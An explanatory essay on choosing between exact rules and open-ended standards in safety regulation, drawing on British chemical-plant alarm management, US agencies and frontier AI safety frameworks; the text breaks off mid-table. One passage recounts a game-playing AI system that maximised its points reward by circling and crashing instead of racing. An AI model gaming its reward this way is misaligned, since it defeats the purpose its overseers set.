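# Should safety regulators enforce open-ended design guidance or binding criteria?

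## What a safety regulator can enforce

A safety regulator is a public body that checks whether companies keep dangerous work under control and can act against those that do not. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does this for chemical plants and many other workplaces. In the United States, several agencies do it, including the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for workplaces and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. All of them use statutes, regulations, codes of practice, industry standards, advice to companies and instructions to their own inspectors. Only some of these texts bind companies. Their criteria range from limits in seconds to open-ended goals, such as a system that people can use, which someone has to interpret. Governments that want to check the companies building the most capable AI systems now face the same choice of texts.

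Suppose an HSE inspector visits a chemical plant while a process is going wrong. In the control room, alarms are arriving faster than the operators can read them, so the operators silence the sound and carry on. They would probably miss an alarm that signalled a real emergency. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced such a barrage for five hours before the explosion there in July 1994.

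An inspector can punish a company only for breaking the law, so even an inspector who can tell that an alarm system is bad has to find a legal duty that the company has breached.

### Binding and exact

Whether a text is binding and whether it is exact are separate questions, though people often combine them in a choice between firm rules and flexible guidance. A text is binding if failing to comply with it is itself a violation of the law. It is exact if two competent inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same facts, and open-ended if someone must use judgement to decide whether a company has complied. Regulators use all four combinations of binding or non-binding and exact or open-ended texts.

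A binding American regulation forbids employers to delay a fire alarm for more than 30 seconds after a detector picks up a fire. The limit is exact, so two inspectors with stopwatches will agree on whether a system passes. It applies only to systems that another OSHA standard requires, so it does not cover detectors that a company fits purely to satisfy its insurer. Employers may also delay the alarm longer if the immediate safety of employees makes this necessary and the emergency plan deals with the delay. OSHA's *Emergency Standards » Fire Detection Systems* gives the example of a suppression system that floods an occupied area with compressed gas, where people need time to get out first. Deciding whether a delay was necessary takes judgement, so this exception is open-ended.

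In the regulation's text on FindLaw, a legal information site, the two duties that come before the 30-second limit are looser still, though they have equal legal force. A system that sets off extinguishers must operate "in time to control or extinguish a fire", and a system for evacuation must give a warning that allows emergency action and safe escape. Neither gives a number, so an inspector who thinks a system is too slow to control a fire has to argue the point, possibly against an engineer.

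The NRC has a binding rule that leaves even more to judgement. It requires a control-room design to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles", and NRC's *Human Factors* lists the guidance documents its staff use to help decide whether a design does.

Guidance without legal force can also be precise or open-ended. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator cannot manage. This figure is easy to check, but a company does not break the law merely by exceeding it. HSE's own advice on alarms is also non-binding, but it is open-ended. It advises companies to make every alarm useful and relevant to the operator, and to give operators enough time to respond before the condition of the plant gets worse.

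The inspector in the flooded control room could reach a clear verdict only by using a text that is not law, because the law that applies contains no number. British regulators get round this by using texts with less legal force to fill in the detail of those with more.

### The ladder from statute to inspectors' instructions

The highest level of safety law in Britain is a statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It places a general duty on employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty is very open-ended, since it names no particular measure, but it is binding, and breaching it is a crime.

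Ministers make regulations under the Act for particular hazards, such as asbestos or major chemical accidents, and these bind companies just as the Act does. Some contain exact requirements, and others apply a general duty to a narrower field.

Inspectors have enforcement powers at these two levels. An improvement notice orders a company to fix a breach by a set date. A prohibition notice stops work that carries a risk of serious injury. Inspectors can also prosecute or, in Scotland, recommend prosecution. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* says that the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution, so inspectors must handle their evidence with that in mind.

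An Approved Code of Practice falls between binding law and guidance. HSE approves each code with a minister's consent. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. Companies may also comply in other ways. But if HSE prosecutes a company and proves that it did not follow the code, the company has the burden of proving that it complied with the law in some other way, and the court will find it at fault if it cannot (HSE, 2024).

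Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells companies that following its guidance is not compulsory and that they are free to take other action, though a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. Inspectors may refer to the guidance when they press a company to improve, but they cannot charge anyone with breaching it.

Guidance for inspectors ranks lowest. It is a regulator's instructions to its own staff on what to look for, and by itself it imposes no duty on companies. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, for example, directs specialist inspectors to check whether a plant has applied recognised standards to the alarms it relies on to prevent a major accident. It also directs them to show the company the guidance, so that the company knows what inspectors expect.

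Codes, guidance and standards matter because the general duty does not specify what a company must do. An inspector who alleges that a company did not do everything reasonably practicable must be able to point to something it should have done. HSE inspectors use relevant good practice, meaning the standards for controlling a risk that HSE accepts as satisfying the law in a given case. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, these standards can come from an approved code, HSE's guidance, a national or international standards body, a trade association, or an unwritten industry-wide practice. HSE expects companies to apply relevant good practice as a minimum, and a company that prefers another method must assure HSE that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice. A non-binding document can therefore set the level of protection the law requires,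 although in hazardous plants even good practice may fall short, and the company must then ask what further measures are reasonable. These instructions date from 2003, and in June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on the subject.

A standard's level of authority also affects how severely an inspector responds when a company fails to meet it. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guides inspectors through this decision in steps. They first deal with any risk of serious injury, if necessary by prohibiting the work or seizing whatever creates the danger. They then estimate the actual risk and compare it with the risk that would remain if the company complied with the law. HSE calls the difference the risk gap. The gap is extreme for a lathe with an unguarded rotating bar, because the bar will probably injure someone seriously, whereas a properly controlled lathe carries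 no likelihood of serious injury.

Inspectors next consider the authority of the standard. HSE calls a standard "defined" if it comes from an act, a regulation or an approved code. It is "established" if it is a published or commonly known standard, such as a European technical standard or an industry's guidance. It is "interpretative" if HSE's specialists put it forward without making it generally available, or if the inspector has worked it out from first principles. The size of the gap and the authority of the standard together give the response that HSE expects as a starting point:

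| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

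Inspectors then adjust for the company's circumstances, including its record, and for the public interest. HSE insists that the model must not replace inspectors' discretion.

Suppose the inspector judges the risk gap in the flooded control room to be substantial. HSE recognises a published standard on alarm management as relevant good practice, so if the company has fallen short of it, the expected response is an improvement notice. If no such standard existed and the inspector reached the same conclusion about the same alarms from first principles, the expected response would be a letter, even though the company would have breached the same general duty.

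A binding duty can still be hard to enforce if nobody has specified what it requires. HSE is prepared to prosecute a company without earlier warning, but in practice only where the risk is high and the company has fallen far short of a clearly stated and widely known standard.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

Regulators and companies usually sort rules by a different set of labels: prescriptive, performance-based, and management-based. These labels are imprecise, and a committee of the US National Academies proposed a replacement in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The committee defined a regulation as a binding command, so its classification excludes voluntary guidance.

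The committee sorted these commands in two ways. A command can concern means, the actions a company must take or avoid, or ends, the results it must reach or avoid. It can also be narrow ("micro" in the committee's terms), aimed at one contributor to a problem, or broad ("macro"), aimed at the problem as a whole. The American car regulator issues both narrow and broad commands. For crashes, it has issued hundreds of standards, each dealing with one contributor, such as lighting, braking or stability. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet it.

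Crossing the two lines gives four cells, shown here with one of the committee's examples and the usual label for each:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Install a particular type of valve ("prescriptive") | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time ("performance-based") |
| Broad | Establish and carry out a safety management programme ("management-based") | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards ("general duty") |

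Most of the confusion comes from the term "performance-based". The American pipeline regulator, which sponsored the study, used it for rules requiring operators to run programmes for finding and repairing defects in their pipes. Operators did not have to show that fewer pipes failed. Many committee members had begun their work believing that the rules required companies to achieve certain safety results. The committee suspected that the label had stuck partly because such rules allow flexibility similar to that of rules about results, and partly because "performance" sounds good to legislators.

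The pipeline rules are more accurately called management-based regulation. The regulator requires a company to plan and run its own risk controls, then checks the plan and how the company carries it out. For example, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the US government required every offshore operator to set up a safety and environmental management system. An operator must identify and assess the risks of its own operations and draw up a plan for managing them. The committee classified such rules under means because they prescribe how a company should manage itself, although they don't specify which valves to use or how many blowouts are acceptable.

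A rule's place in this classification doesn't determine how exact it is, and even prescriptive rules can be inexact. The fire-detection regulation includes a narrow command about means that obliges employers to test their detectors "as often as needed" to keep them reliable, so an inspector still has to decide how often was needed. The 30-second limit fits best among narrow commands about ends, but that group also includes the open-ended duty to operate in time to control a fire. Broad commands vary just as much. Applying "free from recognised hazards" takes a great deal of judgement, whereas a fleet's average fuel economy is a number. A management-based rule could oblige a company to revise its plan at regular intervals or every two years, and only the second wording would let two inspectors agree without discussion. Proposing "performance-based" or "management-based" rules for a new industry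 therefore leaves open how much an inspector will have to judge.

### The question for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at the limit of what is currently possible. It writes its own safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. Offshore operators similarly write their own plans for managing risk.

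A law that requires developers to write a framework and follow it is management-based regulation. It can be binding yet specify very little about what the framework must contain. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards before it releases a dangerous system, an official who doubts that they are appropriate needs some text to measure them against.

The question is whether a safety regulator should judge a company's safety systems against open-ended guidance or binding criteria, and which it should use for the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers. Binding requirements can be inexact, so anyone answering the question has to decide what the law should compel, how exactly it should word each requirement, and who will judge whatever the wording leaves open.

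## The arguments for exact rules and for open-ended standards

Legal scholars call an exact requirement a "rule" and an open-ended one a "standard". The 30-second limit on fire alarms is a rule, and the duty to give a warning that allows safe escape is an open-ended standard. (Engineers also use "standard" for a published technical document, which may be very exact.) Either way, somebody has to work out how much delay is too much. With a rule, the regulator does this before any company installs an alarm. With an open-ended standard, the company makes its own estimate, and an inspector or a court later decides whether it was good enough.

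### The cost of deciding early or late

The best-known argument about how to choose between exact rules and open-ended standards is economic. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observed that an exact rule usually costs more to write, because the regulator must research and settle its content in advance. An open-ended standard costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires and each inspector or judge has to do similar work again. The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up.

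Call the cost of writing F, the cost of deciding one case c, and the number of cases n. The total cost is F + nc. With r for the rule and s for the standard, the rule is cheaper overall when

F_r − F_s < n(c_s − c_r)

The left side is the extra cost of writing the rule, and the right side is what the rule saves over all the cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that an exact rule on alarms costs 10 million to write and 50,000 to apply in each case, while an open-ended standard costs 1 million to write and 500,000 to apply. The rule costs 9 million more to write but saves 450,000 per case, so the two break even at 20 cases. The standard is cheaper for 10 cases, at 6 million against 10.5 million, and the rule is cheaper for 40, at 12 million against 21 million.

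These sums assume that every verdict is right. In practice an inspector may clear a dangerous system or condemn a safe one, and both mistakes cost something. To include them, add to the cost of each case the chance of a wrong verdict multiplied by the average harm it does. The answer can then move a long way in either direction, as these figures, also invented, show:

| Assumption about wrong verdicts | Rule, cost per case | Standard, cost per case | Rule becomes cheaper after |
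|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500,000 | 20 cases |
| Each costs 2 million; the rule gives 10% wrong, the standard 5% | 250,000 | 600,000 | About 26 cases |
| Each costs 2 million; the rule gives 10% wrong, the standard 20% | 250,000 | 900,000 | About 14 cases |
| Each costs 20 million; the rule gives 10% wrong, the standard 5% | 2,050,000 | 1,500,000 | Never |

If the rule gives twice as many wrong verdicts as the standard, as in the second and last rows, it stops being worth writing once the average wrong verdict costs 9 million. A refinery explosion costs far more than that. Most wrong verdicts never lead to an explosion, which lowers the average cost, but in a hazardous industry accuracy can easily matter more than the cost of reaching a verdict.

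The formula also treats every case under an open-ended standard as a new one. Suppose instead that the first five decisions, at 500,000 each, settle the question so clearly that later ones cost only 50,000 each, the same as under the rule. The standard has cost 3.5 million in total after those five decisions, while the rule cost 10 million to write, so the rule remains more expensive however many cases follow. British inspectors get some of this saving from relevant good practice, provided that it is widely known, because a settlement known only to one inspector and one company doesn't save others any work.

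Timing affects safety as well as cost. Kaplow argued that companies are more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out cheaply what that is. An exact rule lets them find out before they act. If a court decides what an open-ended standard requires only after an accident, the decision comes too late to protect the people who were hurt. The reply is that inspectors can visit the plant and tell the company what they expect before an accident happens, but this works only where the regulator has enough inspectors.

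### Why a clear rule may fit badly

A rule that is easy to apply can still give the wrong answer. Diver (1983) proposed three tests of a rule in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. Its words should have a clear and generally accepted meaning ("transparency"). People should be able to apply it to a real situation without too much effort ("accessibility"). Following it should produce the behaviour the policymaker wanted ("congruence").

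He tried the tests on an American rule of 1959 that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. He supposed that the policymaker wants pilots to retire when the expected harm from accidents they might cause outweighs the cost of finding and training a replacement. There are at least three ways to write this down:

- Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday.
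- Nobody may fly if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly if they fall into any of the disqualifying categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

The birthday rule is clear and takes seconds to apply, but it fits its purpose badly. It is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases outside its purpose, such as a healthy and experienced pilot of 61, and under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases within its purpose, such as a pilot of 50 with a failing heart. "Unreasonable risk" seems to fit the purpose much better, but two doctors could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite well, but they are hard to use.

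Fixing one fault in a rule tends to create another. The regulator could soften the birthday rule with an exception for fit pilots, but then it has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is unclear. Diver's exact alternative, that a pilot can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, tests athletic ability rather than fitness to fly. A good medical definition would require the tables again. The regulator could instead start with "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors, such as age, alertness and skill. The list helps very little unless it also states how much each factor counts, which makes the rule harder to apply or a worse fit.

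A rule's clarity depends on how the people who use it understand it, so it can't be judged from the text alone. If every airline and every doctor understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", that wording would be as clear as an explicit age limit. Diver suggested testing a rule by giving it to a sample of the people who must use it, along with a set of hypothetical cases to decide. Their agreement with each other would measure clarity, their agreement with the policymaker would measure fit, and the time they took would measure ease of use. He thought such measures would be expensive and only approximate. Still, a regulator could learn a good deal about whether a requirement is exact by giving ten inspectors the same file and comparing their decisions.

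A rule can be worth keeping even if it fits its purpose imperfectly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

### Box-ticking

Critics say exact rules lead to box-ticking. A company has limited money and attention, and a list of checkable items shows its managers where an inspector will look. They put their effort there and neglect hazards that are not on the list.

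After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, investigators described a "compliance mind-set" among American offshore operators, who aimed to complete a checklist of narrow actions. According to the Transportation Research Board, the regulator had begun encouraging an alternative in the mid-1990s, when it urged operators to follow an industry guide on safety management. It proposed a compulsory system in 2006 and finished the rule in October 2010, about six months after the blowout. This history is weaker evidence against exact rules than it appears, because the investigators were explaining a disaster that had already happened, and the accident figures before it had shown no sign of the problem. Their findings also do not establish that operators with a looser set of duties would have thought harder about their wells.

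Companies can also treat a management-based rule as a paperwork exercise. A manager can buy a risk assessment, file it and never open it again. The Transportation Research Board's committee acknowledged the worry that operators may respond to flexible duties perfunctorily.

A better argument against long lists of narrow rules is that they can't cover every way a plant might fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures happen all the time in complex plants, and that safety devices and skilled operators usually cope with them. Occasionally, he thought, two or more failures combine unexpectedly and defeat these defences. A regulator can write a rule for each valve and each alarm, but not for every combination of failures, especially when every site is different. The company is better placed to look for these combinations at its own site, which is a reason to require it to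 look, but not to word that requirement loosely.

### Proxies that stop working

A company can also obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) calls this "creative compliance". Governments do this too. In 1967 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle, so it was never "in orbit" as the treaty used the words. It could still strike from space and avoid the American early-warning system.

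*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as one example of a general fault. Lawmakers often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy, something easier to define or measure that usually goes along with the purpose. "Governance misspecification" occurs when enforcing the proxy no longer serves the purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course. It scored more by circling endlessly to collect the same bonuses, even though it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

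Proxies are especially unreliable when the technology is new. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home copying of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common. The law added royalties to the price of digital copying equipment, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The law was obsolete within six years. An early MP3 player copied music only from hard drives, so a court held that the law did not apply to it.

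American limits on supercomputer exports went wrong more slowly. The government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million operations per second. As ordinary machines caught up, officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold could have worked, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

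The Institute for Law & AI expects similar trouble with thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold becomes over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper, because more developers cross it, including some whose models are no longer unusual. It also becomes under-inclusive as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computation.

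These cases show that exact definitions can fail badly, but not how often they do. The institute chose them to explain a type of failure and did not count the technical rules that have worked for decades. One of its examples, an American computer-crime law, is also evidence against loose wording. The law punishes anyone who uses a computer "without authorization" or goes beyond the access they have. Read literally, it covers sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work. Prosecutors used it to charge people with breaking a website's terms of service before the courts narrowed its meaning.

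Lawmakers and regulators have several ways to keep an exact rule from becoming outdated, though none is reliable. Lawmakers can state the rule's purpose in the text so that courts can interpret the proxy accordingly, but the Institute for Law & AI concedes that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. They can also require the regulator to review the rule periodically, but American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality. Or the regulator can update the rule quickly. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a new rule that covered the redesigned chips, and waived the usual waiting period so that it took effect in less than a week.

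American regulators can also avoid much of the delay by putting the details in non-binding guidance, which they can revise without a formal consultation but cannot enforce.

### Unequal treatment, capture and timidity

The first argument against open-ended standards is that the outcome may depend on who applies them. If the text does not settle whether a plant complies, the decision may depend on the inspector's training, temper or opinion of the company, and two similar plants may be treated differently. An exact rule reduces this danger because it defines which cases are alike and leaves the inspector less to decide.

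American institutions have taken the danger of vague standards seriously. In 1973 a state court stopped Oregon's liquor licensing board from refusing further applications under a vague "public interest" test until it had adopted written rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, has generally favoured precision. It urged the securities regulator, for example, to state its policies in rules "to the maximum feasible extent". But in 1969 a federal court told the communications regulator that it had to consider requests for waivers, because rules that allow no exceptions raise legal difficulties of their own.

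The waiver case points to a weakness in the argument from equality. An over-inclusive rule is also unfair, because it treats the fit pilot and the sick pilot alike. Inspectors who think a rule is absurd may also quietly stop enforcing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in the 1990s that rigid rules can lead officials to use hidden discretion in this way. The official still chooses whom to pursue, but gives no reasons that anyone could challenge. Under an open-ended standard, the official at least has to argue that the company fell short.

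Open-ended standards also leave more room for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials and companies work out what such standards mean by talking to each other, and the company knows its plant better, can afford more experts and deals with the regulator year after year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two sides have agreed on a sensible reading or a lenient one. Companies can also influence exact rules by lobbying over the numbers while the regulator is writing them, and a weak number then protects every company that meets it. But the number is public, so a union or a rival expert can challenge it.

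Open-ended standards can also make regulators timid. An inspector needs only a measurement to enforce a numerical limit, but needs an argument that will survive an appeal to enforce a requirement that something be "appropriate". HSE's enforcement model includes some of this caution, since it sets milder responses where no published standard exists.

Financial regulators have the longest experience with this kind of law. "Principles-based regulation" means regulating through broad statements of what firms should achieve, with fewer detailed rules, and Britain's Financial Services Authority moved towards it in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Black found that its promised benefits could each turn into something like their opposite, and described seven of these paradoxes:

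| Matter | What principles can bring | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A clearer view of aims and responsibilities | Some readers, particularly lawyers, find the text harder to interpret |
| Communication | A statement of what a rule is for | The broad wording gets in the way of the message |
| Compliance | Freedom for firms to find new methods | Firms play safe because they don't know what enforcers will accept |
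| Enforcement | Flexibility for regulators facing events they did not foresee | Regulators play safe too, particularly without political support |
| Internal management | More scope for a firm's compliance staff | The work overloads them unless they are already strong |
| Ethics | A culture of doing the right thing | Firms ration their compliance effort by risk, which stunts that culture |
| Trust | Better relations between firms and regulators | The system works only if they trust each other already |

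The entries on compliance and enforcement contradict the usual complaint that loose law simply lets companies do as they please. A cautious company may do more than the law requires, or keep using an old method it knows the regulator will accept even when a new one would be safer. A cautious regulator may rarely use its wide powers. Both can happen in the same industry, but a regulator can't assume the mistakes will cancel out.

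The financial crisis does little to settle the choice between principles and detailed rules. Black (2010) writes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that it gave principles-based regulation "a severe battering", but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". Finance is also an imperfect model for safety. The Financial Services Authority could impose penalties with little involvement from the courts, while British safety regulators often had to prosecute to punish a breach. A regulator that has to persuade a court will probably find vague wording harder to enforce.

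### The evidence on results

Very little of this argument is based on measurement. The Transportation Research Board's committee concluded that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on what works under which conditions is lacking.

It is hard to tell whether a regulation prevents catastrophes, because they are rare. Imagine an industry that suffers one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new regulation meant to halve the risk. If the regulation did nothing, there would still be about a 61% chance of no disaster in the next ten years. If it worked as intended, the chance would be about 78%. Ten years without a disaster therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the regulation works, and a single disaster doesn't prove that it failed.

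The committee suggested tracking near misses and other warning signs, which are more common than major accidents. It doubted that they follow the risk of such accidents closely enough to serve as legal limits, but thought they could help a regulator see whether its approach was having an effect.

Researchers have better data on pollution, because American factories report their toxic releases every year. Some states passed management-based laws requiring plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for cutting pollution. In a study published in 2007, the economist Lori Bennear compared plants in states with and without these laws, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution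 in the first place.

This is evidence that making companies plan can change what they do, but it has limits. The plants reported their own releases, and states that chose to pass such laws may have differed in other ways. Pounds released are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a pound of one chemical can be much more dangerous than a pound of another. Above all, a plant can see from its bills whether a plan to use less solvent worked, but it may never learn whether a plan to prevent an explosion was any good. Bennear also compared plants that had a planning duty with plants that didn't, so the results don't show whether a regulator should word that duty exactly or loosely.

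### Conditions for leaving room

Without better measurements, a regulator has to reason from the characteristics of the industry it regulates. The Transportation Research Board's committee set out conditions under which broad, flexible duties are likely to work, rather than recommending one regulatory design for all hazardous industries. Those conditions are also relevant to how much any requirement should leave to judgement.

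The case for flexibility is stronger when sites vary more. If plants use different processes and face different dangers, the regulator can't know every risk in advance, and a single numerical limit will suit many of them badly. Cary Coglianese, who later sat on the committee, and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ widely and a regulator can't easily measure the result it wants. These reasons are weaker when sites are much alike. The regulator can then study the hazard once, write an exact rule and apply it hundreds of times, so this is where exact rules have their greatest cost advantage.

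Regulators also need more skill to enforce flexible duties. Their staff must be able to audit a company's plan, check in the field whether people follow it, and push a reluctant company to improve. In the break-even example, unskilled inspectors raise the share of wrong verdicts under the open-ended standard, so the exact rule breaks even sooner. An agency short of experts may still prefer open wording, because it doesn't know enough to choose a good number either. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make that judgement about frontier AI and call for regulators' capacity to be built up urgently.

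A company that has to find and rank its own risks also needs engineers who can do it and managers who will act on the results. Large operators may have both, but a small operator may be much better served by a list of rules. The committee advised regulators to consider helping an industry through the change to flexible duties, and warned that these duties will probably disappoint if the necessary skills are missing and nobody can develop them.

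A regulator can also combine both kinds of wording, as most do. The Financial Services Authority kept a handbook of several thousand pages even after it moved towards principles. Black recommended combining them in tiers, so that detailed rules specify what the principles require in some areas, and the regulator can use the principles against companies that exploit gaps between the rules. A chemical plant would then face exact limits for well-understood hazards and a general duty for everything else.

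## Guidance for inspectors: alarm systems in British chemical plants

The explosion at the Milford Haven refinery followed a thunderstorm on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, and the storm disturbed several other units. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit still running in the cracking plant that the distillation unit supplied.

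According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the outlet valve of a process vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which was not designed to take it. A pipe at the flare drum failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

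In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. It also found that the control-panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, the plant had been modified without an assessment of the consequences, and staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A better alarm system might not have prevented the explosion on its own, since a false valve reading can mislead an operator even when few alarms are sounding.

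No British law limited the number of alarms, and none does today. HSE deals with excessive alarms through a general duty, industry standards and several layers of guidance for inspectors.

### How many alarms are too many

In 1998 HSE published a review of how the chemical and power industries bought, designed and managed their alarm systems. A year later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published a guide to alarm systems, usually known as EEMUA 191. HSE did not write the guide, but according to EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, it endorsed the third edition as "sensible, proportionate, reasonable and balanced advice".

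The guide's two best-known figures concern the rate of alarms. *Alarm management*, a page on the specialist website Human Factors 101, gives them as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. A comparison in IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) shows that IEC 62682, the international standard on alarm management, is almost identical on both points.

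At Milford Haven the alarms came at 25 a minute, or 250 in ten minutes, which is at least 25 times the benchmark for an upset and 250 times the benchmark for normal running. Even if the two operators shared the work evenly, each had about 125 alarms in ten minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the upset benchmark covers the first ten minutes and these operators were hours into their emergency, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

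Engineers also set targets for the share of alarms at each priority. If every alarm is labelled urgent, the label doesn't help operators decide what to do first. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, lists typical targets of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a university thesis, Hills compared two companies' alarm records with the industry standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard. With a 5% target, that would be more than a quarter of all alarms.

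The EEMUA benchmarks for alarm rates are also demanding. Investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. According to Human Factors 101, many major-hazard sites would probably find the benchmarks hard to meet. If Parliament made them binding now, much of the industry might be breaking the law.

### The duty and the benchmark

British plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, or COMAH. HSE and the environmental agencies enforce the regulations jointly as the "competent authority", with the nuclear regulator taking HSE's place at nuclear sites. The regulations place a general duty on every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit their harm to people and the environment.

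This duty is binding and very open-ended. It doesn't mention alarms, so the link to them comes from guidance. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016), which inspectors call the delivery guide, applies the duty to human performance. Under the guide, a company that relies on people as one of its necessary measures should treat their reliability as rigorously as its engineering. A company that counts on an operator to hear an alarm and close a valve therefore has to show that the operator can do it, much as it would have to show that an automatic valve works.

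The more safety a company claims from an alarm, the more it has to show. HSE separates alarms that protect against a major accident into two classes. In the lower class, the company claims that the operator's response cuts the risk by a factor of up to ten, so the response may fail one time in ten or more often. If the company claims a larger reduction, the alarm falls into the upper class. The alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to act then count together as a safety system, all of which must meet a stricter engineering standard. Both classes need more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm.

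Inspectors use relevant good practice as their benchmark. HSE's guidance on operator response, last updated in 2020, names the British versions of two international standards as relevant good practice, one on alarm management and one on safety systems. It lists EEMUA 191 only as a related document, but the 2016 delivery guide uses EEMUA 191 as its example of relevant good practice on alarms. The discrepancy seldom matters because the alarm-rate figures nearly agree, but a company could reasonably ask which document it is supposed to meet.

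### What inspectors ask and how they score the answers

HSE published its Inspectors' Human Factors Toolkit in 2005 so that general inspectors without specialist training could examine human factors at smaller major-hazard sites. Inspectors can also use it to investigate accidents and assess companies' safety reports. The toolkit consists of question sets. The set on competence includes a form with a column of questions and blank columns for the site's response, the inspector's view and the improvements needed.

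Before the visit, the inspector asks for the site's alarm philosophy, which is its written policy on what deserves an alarm, and for any list of alarms with their purposes and required responses. The inspector also asks whether the philosophy is clearly linked to the company's assessment of major accidents. The guidance, which InstrumentationTools' *Alarm handling* reposts with a credit to HSE, gives a rough threshold of 20 safety-critical alarms, above which a site is probably relying too much on its operators.

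The delivery guide came later and adds scores. The competent authority had analysed dangerous incidents up to 2014 and found that poor design of plants and processes was an important underlying cause, so it made design one of six inspection topics. Alarms belong to this topic, which a human-factors specialist normally inspects. The guide is still in use. In March 2026, Nixon and Johnson, two of HSE's specialist inspectors, described how they use it to evaluate alarm systems.

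The guide lists success criteria for every topic except organisational change, shift work and staffing, and the inspector compares the site with them. Hardly any of the criteria are exact, and none gives a maximum number of alarms. Alarms should be "well-justified and suitably-prioritised", and staff should be able to see and hear the important ones and have time to respond. The design criteria also cover whether staff are willing to shut the plant down, which staff at Milford Haven were not.

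The inspector then gives the topic a single score from 10 to 60, where a high score is bad:

| Score | Label | What the inspector finds | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exemplary | All criteria fully met | None |
| 20 | Fully compliant | Most criteria fully met | Advice |
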